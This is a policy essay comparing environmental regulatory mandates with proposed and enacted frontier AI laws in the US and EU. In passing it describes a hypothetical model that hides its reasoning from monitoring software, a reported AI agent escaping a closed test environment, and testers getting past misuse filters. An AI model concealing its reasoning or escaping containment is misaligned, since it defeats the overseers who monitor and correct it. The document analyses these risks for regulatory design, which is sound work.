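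Costs and benefits alone predicted at least 85 percent of the decisions in each group. EPA therefore seems to have weighed cost even under the section that did not allow it, until a court intervened. It then followed the court's instructions closely. In 1990, for example, it required benzene waste controls that cost $98 million a year and prevented about one cancer every two years, or roughly $180 million per case. Before the controls, the most exposed neighbors faced a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 1,000.

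Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, a summary by the same economists, concludes, surprisingly, that EPA had regulated more strictly under the statutes that required balancing than under the one that ignored cost. The evidence for this is limited. In the decisions before 1987 that Van Houtven and Cropper list, EPA adopted no option that cost more than about $14 million per case and rejected none that cost less than about $70 million, so any threshold between those figures would explain its choices, including the $49 million for asbestos. The pesticide estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of $30 million. The finding that EPA considered cost when it was not supposed to is much more secure, and it fits Livermore and Revesz's later evidence that health-based air standards are often weaker than cost-benefit analysis would support.

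Congress had put the burden of proving a pesticide safe on its maker. But according to a footnote in the study, EPA was significantly less likely to ban a use of a pesticide when it had no estimate of the cancer risk to people who ate the food, so in practice the burden seems to have fallen on the agency. EPA was also less likely to ban a use when it had no estimate of the cost. Missing information of either kind therefore tended to keep a pesticide on the market.

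The wording of a mandate matters mostly when someone can enforce it in court. EPA had been setting limits on hazardous air pollutants for more than a decade before the 1987 ruling.

### Value choices presented as science

*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) offers an explanation for why agencies are slow and rarely candid under what Wagner calls science-based mandates. She includes the statutes on workplace chemicals and pesticides as well as those on clean air, so the term covers nearly any test that requires an estimate of harm.

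To set a limit under such a mandate, an agency first has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a value choice. Then it has to find the concentration that poses that much risk, which science can only partly determine. Researchers can count nasal tumors in mice that breathe high concentrations of formaldehyde, but they cannot measure what low concentrations do to people, so someone has to choose an assumption about those effects. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions like this "trans-science" because they can be stated in scientific terms but not answered by science.

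Wagner argues that agencies present these choices as scientific findings to avoid accountability for them. Some agency scientists keep looking for a scientific answer that does not exist, which delays the rule. Others decide according to their own values, and the public never learns that anyone made a choice. She wants agencies to state where the science stops and courts to check that they do so accurately.

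This describes EPA's 1997 decision on fine particles well, since the agency had to set the standard somewhere above zero and could not give cost as a reason. It describes the lead standards less well. In 1978 EPA acknowledged that its margin of safety was "judgmental", and in 2008 it said that no scientific guideline determined how much IQ loss to prevent. An agency can be candid about a value choice as long as its statute allows the reason for that choice.

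### Why technology-based standards came faster

Wagner also argues that technology-based standards have achieved more because agencies can write them without first working out a safe dose. By her count, agencies issued three to ten times as many of them as science-based standards in the same time. Under the science-based approach, EPA set limits for only seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades, although Congress eventually listed 189. For toxic water pollutants, EPA issued about two standards a year until it switched to a technology basis in the 1970s, and seven or eight a year afterward. Within ten years of the switch, it had covered 26 of 28 industrial groups and all 126 substances on its list.

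The need for evidence of harm also affected which substances agencies chose to regulate. Definitive studies of people existed for all but one of the hazardous air pollutants that EPA regulated before 1990. Few chemicals have been studied that thoroughly, and those few are not necessarily the most dangerous. A company whose product nobody had studied was therefore fairly safe from regulation.

Wagner's comparison probably overstates the effect of the mandate itself. When Congress switched water and air pollution to technology-based limits, it also named the substances EPA had to regulate, which removed a separate source of delay. The number of standards also doesn't measure their benefits, since a technology-based limit may require little more than companies already do.

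Technology-based standards also require a lot of information. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points out that a regulator has to know each firm's options and costs, and that a uniform standard can be needlessly expensive if the regulator lacks this information. McCubbin found that EPA still considers a pollutant's toxicity when it chooses a technology, but uses much simpler measures than a health-based standard would require.

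Even so, Wagner is right on the main point, that agencies can usually learn what a control device does sooner than what a low dose does. *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* adds that technology-based standards are easier to enforce and adapt.

An agency with a cost-benefit mandate needs both kinds of information. In 1995 the House passed a bill that would have made a cost-benefit test override the tests in existing statutes. *The Societal Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Driesen 1997) reports that EPA's administrator estimated that complying with the bill as first proposed would take 980 more employees and over $220 million. EPA opposed such a change, so it had reason to estimate high, but the work would still have been considerable.

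### The dispute over cost per life saved

Critics of health-based and technology-based mandates often cite tables that rank rules by cost per life saved. Viscusi (2024) blames restrictive mandates for an "inordinately high cost per life saved". The best-known early table is from *A Review of the Record*, in which Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, ranked 44 rules in 1986. A reprint, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, lists safer steering columns first, with 1,300 lives saved a year at $100,000 per life. Rules on carcinogens make up most of the more expensive half.

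Morrall replaced the agencies' estimates of risk in 12 cases with published ones he thought more accurate, and chose a middle estimate where an agency had relied on its highest. He also discounted both costs and lives at 10 percent a year. This makes cancer rules look much more expensive, because the deaths they prevent are often decades away. At that rate, a death 30 years from now counts as about one-seventeenth of a death today, so a rule that spends $1 million now for each such death it prevents appears to cost $17 million per life.

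Morrall defended discounting by arguing that it would be absurd to prefer saving 100 lives in ten years to saving 99 now at the same cost. Lisa Heinzerling attacked the practice in a 1998 article, and Donohue defended it in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. Morrall's example is a good argument for some discounting, but it would work just as well at 1 percent, so it does not justify a rate of 10 percent.

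In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and John Graham of Harvard compared 185 ways of saving lives, including medical treatment, and calculated that the United States could save another 60,200 people a year by spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder".

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, went back to the underlying sources. Of the 90 environmental measures in the comparison, 79 had never taken effect. EPA had rejected or never proposed most of them, and a court had overturned others, including the asbestos bans. Tengs said the calculation had assumed zero spending on only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental measures that nobody had required as at least partly in use. It then moved the money supposedly spent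 on them to better uses. Tengs replied that, according to experts, companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Heinzerling found this implausible because the controls were so expensive, and she was probably right.

She also showed that more than half of the 60,200 lives depended on changes in medicine, and less than 2 percent on moving money within EPA's programs. So even if the total were correct, we could learn very little from it about environmental mandates.

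Morrall's table has a milder version of the same problem, though he labeled the eight rules that agencies had rejected. Seven of them were EPA limits on hazardous air pollutants. EPA rejected these under a section that did not let it consider cost, so the rejections are better evidence that the agency avoided very expensive rules than that its mandate forced it to adopt them.

The tables show that some rules save lives far more cheaply than others. Four car-design standards accounted for 75 percent of the lives saved by the final rules in Morrall's list. But a legislature usually cannot redirect the money to where it would save more lives. In 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), a congressman argued that spending the $8 billion cost of new air standards on mammograms would save more women. Companies would have spent most of that money, and they would not have spent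 it on mammograms if EPA had dropped the standards.

Such tables also leave out any hazard whose death toll nobody has estimated, so they are least useful for poorly understood hazards. OMB's *Analytical Perspectives* acknowledges that the ten rules in a later official table were not a random sample, because OMB could include only rules with enough data.

### Features of a hazard that bear on the choice

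The cases suggest that no mandate is best for every danger. Six features of a hazard affect which one will work.

**Measurability.** A cost-benefit mandate works well when analysts can estimate the harm with and without a rule, as they could for leaded gasoline by 1985. If they can give only a range, break-even analysis may still be enough to decide whether the rule is justified. If they can't give even a range, an agency that must show that benefits exceed costs will usually be unable to act, and a precautionary or technology-based test is more practical.

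A health-based mandate leads to a clear standard only when the substance has a known safe level. EPA found safe levels for three PFAS chemicals, but not for lead, fine particles or arsenic.

**Reversibility.** Waiting for evidence is more dangerous when the harm is permanent or keeps growing after exposure stops. By the reasoning in *International Harvester*, if wrongly granting a delay would do four times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, EPA could refuse once it saw more than a 20 percent chance that companies could comply. Regulation can also do permanent damage, for example by closing a plant that will never reopen, so a legislature has to compare the two kinds of harm. Tightening a rule in steps gives the agency a chance to correct it if it proves too weak or too strict.

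A technology-based mandate needs a control technology that is at least close to ready. Catalytic converters met this condition in 1973, but affordable battery cars did not in the 1990s. When no control is close to ready, the agency has to either restrict the activity or accept the danger.

**Number of firms.** Because there were hundreds of power plants, EPA could base its minimum limits on the cleanest 12 percent and be confident that others could match them. In an industry of three or four companies, the best company's performance may be a fluke, or all of them may be careless. A small group of large companies is easier to inspect, but it also controls most of the technical information, and the government will hesitate to shut any of them down. Carmakers benefited from both their control of information and the government's reluctance to shut them down.

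**Speed of change.** OSHA's benzene limit dates from 1987 and its limit on lead in workplace air from 1978, but EPA's estimate of what General Motors could achieve went out of date in 11 months. When technology changes that quickly, a fixed limit soon becomes too weak or pointless, so a mandate needs a schedule for revising it. Congress requires EPA to review its limits on hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years. That may be often enough for coal plants, whose equipment lasts for decades, but companies that replace their products every year could release several generations of them between reviews.

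## What AI laws and bills say about acceptable risk

Congress has not yet given any agency a mandate for frontier AI, but its members drafted several in 2026. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws. The American laws and bills cover mostly the same catastrophic dangers, but they differ on who decides how much danger is acceptable and by what test.

### The benefits test in the FRONTIER Act

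The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, contains an explicit test for acceptable risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets when its safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. A broader June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had already defined the phrase, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The bill followed seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

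A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

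The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit mandate is unusual because it compares the benefits of a product with its dangers, much as federal pesticide law does, whereas most of the cost-benefit tests in earlier cases compare the benefits of a rule with its costs.

Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes the FRONTIER test. Suppose also that a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent. An agency that compared the safeguard's benefits with its cost would require it, because it reduces the expected harm by $9 billion. The FRONTIER test would not require it, because the model passes without it. A second model that was just as dangerous but brought only $5 billion in benefits would fail, because the test allows less danger when a model is less useful.

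The definition also makes it easier to count benefits than harms. A benefit only has to be "anticipated", and the bill does not specify who anticipates it or whether the developer's own profits count. A risk has to be foreseeable, material and large enough for a single incident to meet the threshold, so ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not count.

The word "ensure" favors caution. The safeguards must be adequate to ensure that the benefits are greater, so a reviewer who is unsure of that has good reason to find the safeguards inadequate. On that reading, missing evidence about a danger would count against the developer, unlike in the 1991 asbestos case.

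### Private verifiers would apply the test

Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by the government, would ordinarily apply this test. Only very large developers would face it, and each would have to hire one of these organizations. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

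A verifier would examine the company's safeguards and governance, including how it uses models internally, and report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would license the verifiers. Applicants for a license would propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two licensed verifiers might measure the same danger differently. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had not fixed it. The Under Secretary would therefore also have to apply the benefits test, at least in hindsight.

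The main risk for a careless verifier is probably losing its license. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that a verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

A company whose model fails the test would have to answer the verifier in writing, and it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules. But the section on verification does not forbid releasing the model. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap, because the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

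The gap may make the arrangement easier to defend in court. In a 2025 case on telephone subsidies, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run the program because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of decisions. A verifier with the final say over which models could be sold would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than one that mainly gives advice.

### What the Commerce Department could set by rule

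The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and comply with it. An outside auditor would check their compliance each year.

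Each framework would have to identify the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". An ambitious official might try to set those thresholds by rule, as a minimum requirement. Developers would answer that the quoted phrase leaves the choice to them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, supports their reading by calling the rulemaking power "narrow". Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide which reading was best.

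A company must also explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" practices for reducing risk. This is a weak technology-based element because it refers to what the industry already does but does not require every company to match the best performer.

The department could also narrow the set of companies and models the bill covers, but not expand it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could only raise that threshold. The bill requires the official to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking into account gains in efficiency. Those gains let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that.

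### The emergency power

A separate provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If a verifier found a failure that posed such a risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

This trigger resembles an endangerment finding more than a cost-benefit test, because the Secretary does not have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits. But the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, which leaves room to consider the drawbacks of stopping a popular model. The Secretary could also act without showing that the company has a feasible way to make the model safe.

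According to the summary of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order from the Secretary would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. A company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" describes the risk and not, as in ordinary use, the harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years arguably presents a risk today. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could act against any catastrophic risk. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant the word to add something. In the 1975 *Reserve Mining* case, judges gave a company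 time to comply partly because they thought the danger was not imminent, and courts might be similarly reluctant to let the Secretary halt a major product over a distant harm.

If the narrower reading is right, the Secretary could not act against a model that failed the benefits test unless its danger was also imminent. The July bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

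### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of three serious bills on frontier AI. The bill still relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two of them are still talking.

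Their comparison does not mention the benefits test, so it does not show whether July's definition survives. Whether it survives matters more in this bill than it would in a stricter one because, without federal standards, the verifiers' conclusions depend on the statute's definition of adequate safeguards. If Congress deleted the definition without replacing it, each verifier would in effect choose its own mandate.

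The sponsors have changed their position on state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new catastrophic-risk transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

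### Government standards and licenses

The other two bills give the government a larger role. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
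|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers |
| Who decides what is safe enough | Verifiers, using the benefits test | Government, by setting standards | Government, by approving each model |
| What can stop a release | An emergency order | A decision by the Commerce Secretary | Lack of approval |

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet the government's safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues write that the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed "unacceptably dangerous". That phrase is their description, and it would be too vague as a mandate because it doesn't specify whether a danger is unacceptable when it exceeds a fixed level, when a company could feasibly reduce it, or when it outweighs the model's benefits. An agency needs to know which test to use when it sets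 binding standards, and a court needs to know which test applies when it reviews them.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on the resources used to develop a model. CAISI could also make them maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

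A limit on growth does not fit any of the three families of mandate. It restricts how fast the hazard can increase, without first setting an acceptable level of harm or identifying a control that works. It could give evaluators time to study one generation of models before the next arrives. But companies would "specify" the bounds themselves, so the limit's effect depends largely on whether CAISI could reject a bound as too loose.

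According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also give the Secretary emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That authority would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model that posed an immediate danger but would have no binding standards for dangers that develop more slowly.

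The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". When evidence is missing, a licensing requirement would keep a model off the market until someone approved it, whereas the July FRONTIER bill would let the model go on sale unless the Secretary found an imminent danger. But licensing does not determine how much risk is acceptable. An official could approve a model because it was safer than its rivals or because its benefits were large, unless the statute ruled out one of those reasons.

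Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, under which models need approval before release. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could abandon either policy more easily than it could change a statute.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. On December 4, however, Hashim and colleagues described the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of its kind.

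On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government and "not AI companies". The revised FRONTIER Act falls short of this because it has no binding federal standards, but the coalition's letter did not include a test for setting them either. Having an agency set the standards instead of companies makes someone publicly accountable for the decision, but the agency will still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

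### State laws leave the level to the developer

The enacted state laws mostly require companies to have a safety plan and follow it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish such frameworks.

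California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, how they reduce catastrophic risks, and how they review those measures before deploying a model. The law defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage). It does not set an acceptable probability of such an event or a test for determining one.

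A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that promises not to release a model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe breaks the law if it releases one at 2 percent, while a competitor whose framework allows 5 percent can release a model at 4 percent and comply. Publication discourages weak promises because customers, employees and legislators can see them, and the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

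Under these laws, the state enforces a level of safety that the company chose. The laws contain no health-based, technology-based or cost-benefit mandate in the usual sense. They can still be useful, because a regulator can check whether a company kept a promise more easily than it can calculate the risk of a new model. But the state has no independent standard for rejecting a promise that is too weak.

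Earlier bills did set a standard for acceptable risk. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The following year Scott Wiener, the senator who had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53, which relied on disclosure instead.

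New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

The "unreasonable risk" wording that both states dropped was vague, because an agency or court can judge such risk by considering cost, as under the old version of the federal chemicals law, or without considering it, as under the new version. But the wording would have let a state sue over a reckless release even if the company had fully followed its own framework.

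### Acceptable risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses different tests for different kinds of AI. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

This mandate combines a technology-based test with a limit on the remaining risk. The technology-based test looks stricter than OSHA's because it is based only on technical feasibility, not on what an industry can also afford. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal would have gone further by requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The limit on remaining risk could keep a system off the market even after its provider had done everything technically feasible. The article does not specify who judges whether the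 remaining risk is acceptable, but the provider runs the risk management system, so it decides first.

Those words do not apply to frontier models as such. The act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in it if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and California's law. Article 55 requires providers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not specify how far they must mitigate them.

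The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail missing from the EU AI Act. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act, or show compliance another way. A signatory commits to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework and must define in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It normally does this by dividing each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the current model has not reached, so that the company has to plan for a more dangerous model.

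The signatory must then include a "safety margin" when it applies those criteria. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. It resembles the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety". However, EPA chooses both the limit and the margin for air pollution, while under the code the company proposes both and must justify them.

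Under the code, a company that decides the risk is unacceptable may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The FRONTIER Act's section on verifiers attaches no consequence to a judgment that the risk is unacceptable. Because the code refers to the state of the art, a framework that was good enough in 2025 may not be good enough two years later, even if the company has changed nothing.

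The Commission can overrule the company's answer under Article 93. It may require a provider to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall where necessary and appropriate. Unlike the Commerce Secretary under the July FRONTIER bill, the Commission does not have to find that the danger is imminent.

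## Each mandate applied to a frontier AI model

This section applies each mandate to the same hypothetical frontier AI model. Its developer earns $40 billion a year and wants to release the model now. Testers have found that it can carry out a serious cyberattack with almost no human help and that it gives biology students useful advice on making a pathogen. Filters block most dangerous requests, but skilled testers get past them within a week. The model also sometimes conceals its reasoning from the software that monitors it, and nobody knows how to train it to stop. The agency can approve the release, attach conditions, or hold the model for six months while the developer improves its safeguards. Holding it would forgo $5 billion in benefits.

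### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

Under a health-based mandate, the agency would ignore the $5 billion. It would need a limit on the probability of catastrophe and an estimate of the probability that this model would cause one.

Some industries already have ceilings on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing may not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

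Britain limits a person's yearly risk of death to 1 in 10,000 and treats 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits would give odd results for AI. A catastrophe that killed 10,000 of the 340 million people in the United States would kill about 1 in 34,000, so a model could have a 3.4 percent yearly chance of causing it while each person's risk stayed at 1 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the model's chance of causing it would have to be 1 in a million or less to keep each person's risk at that level. The agency would do better to cap the probability of the catastrophe.

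The best argument for a ceiling is that nobody can undo a catastrophe, and a company can nearly always describe benefits large enough to outweigh a small chance of one. A legislature that wrote the number into law would also have to state how much risk it accepts. Developers rarely do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of the companies' safety plans, gave one developer 8 percent on defining its risk tolerance. The developer considered a model dangerous if it could give a non-expert the expert-level help needed to make and use a weapon of mass destruction, but did not specify how likely or how severe a disaster it would accept.

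The strongest objection to a health-based mandate is that nobody can measure compliance. An agency would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that a model's yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a shortcut for AI systems in general. A regulator sets an acceptable probability of failure. Testers then feed the system thousands of slightly altered inputs and calculate an upper bound on how often it fails, without needing access to its internal workings. The paper demonstrates the method on an automated braking system, where failures come from random variation in the inputs. It deliberately leaves out malicious attacks, where an attacker keeps searching for a request that works instead of sending random ones. Such attacks are the main danger from the invented model.

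An agency could instead build up an estimate from parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts divide a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps, estimate how much AI help raises the chance of success at each step, and run many simulations to get a range for the total damage. The report draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who broadly agreed that capability tests are a poor substitute for this work. A test can show that a model can write malicious code, but not how many people will use it for that or how well their targets will defend themselves. Analysts rely heavily on expert judgment to estimate those numbers.

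*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. With practical precautions, they still put all 24 risks above 5 percent. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or, a much lower bar, $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies. But even if the 21.5 percent were a hundred times too high, the risk would be about 1 in 2,300 a year, more than four times the level that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

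Whether a ceiling amounts to a ban therefore depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to prove that the invented model's risk was below 1 in 10,000, it would fail, and the agency would have to refuse the release. A developer could still get a weaker model approved by showing that the model cannot perform the dangerous steps, so this would not ban AI in general. If the agency had to prove that the risk was above 1 in 10,000, it would fail too, and the ceiling would stop almost nothing. Supporters of a strict ceiling can reply that an agency should refuse a model whose safety nobody can demonstrate. That position is reasonable for a risk of extinction but harder to defend for a risk of $1 billion in damage.

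A limit on each model's risk also has to account for the risk from all the others. If developers released 50 models a year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance from a year's releases would be about 1 in 200. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers increasingly measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and that some use competitors' models as the baseline. Total risk can then keep rising even if each release looks harmless.

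### A limit on capability

An agency cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe, so it might limit something it can observe. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits of this kind on November 30, 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability and could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that even if a system were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

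One suggested measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. An agency could run this test itself on text the developer had never seen, so perplexity is far easier to check than a probability of catastrophe.

But perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, so two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they hack or how readily they obey a criminal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A strict limit on perplexity would also push developers to improve models in ways the measure does not capture, such as by doing more reinforcement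 learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores.

Another element of the proposal would suit an agency better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal would base its first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor that reasoning, compared with earlier models. The invented model would probably fail such a limit because it conceals its reasoning, and the agency would not have to estimate how many people it might kill.

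Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair in that nothing now binds OpenAI, but it is less fair to the idea, since a legislature could set the limit, appoint an inspector and specify the penalty.

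Any capability limit would also need a margin of safety, which Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out of their own thresholds.

### The best safeguards any developer has achieved

Under a feasibility mandate, the agency would decide how strict to be by finding out which safeguards work and whether this developer could adopt and afford them. It would not need to know the probability of a catastrophe.

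Developers have recently shown that several safeguards are achievable. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a model it released in October 2026. Safety engineers generally prefer designing a danger out of a product to guarding against it, because guards fail, and removing data is the closest equivalent in AI. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Removing data is feasible, but it is a weak safeguard because it canceled only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Moonshot's previous model, which had scored 33 percent.

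Delaying a model is also feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. An agency could cite both cases if another developer called a pause impossible. Neither case shows that a pause achieves much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

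For the invented model, the agency could require the developer to remove the data on cyberattacks and pathogens, and to hold the release until its filters were as hard to get past as the best in the industry. The developer would have little basis for objecting to the cost, since OSHA's rule of thumb of 1 percent of revenue would come to $400 million a year. Even a delay that cost it $3 billion would not threaten its survival. For companies this rich, the economic half of the feasibility test barely limits the agency, which can require nearly anything that works. It would have to be more careful about smaller rivals, because a rule that only the three richest developers could afford would change the industry's competitive structure.

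The best argument for a technology-based mandate is that the agency can get the facts it needs, such as how long testers take to break through a filter, which they can find out in a week. The agency can then bring careless developers up to the level of careful ones without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

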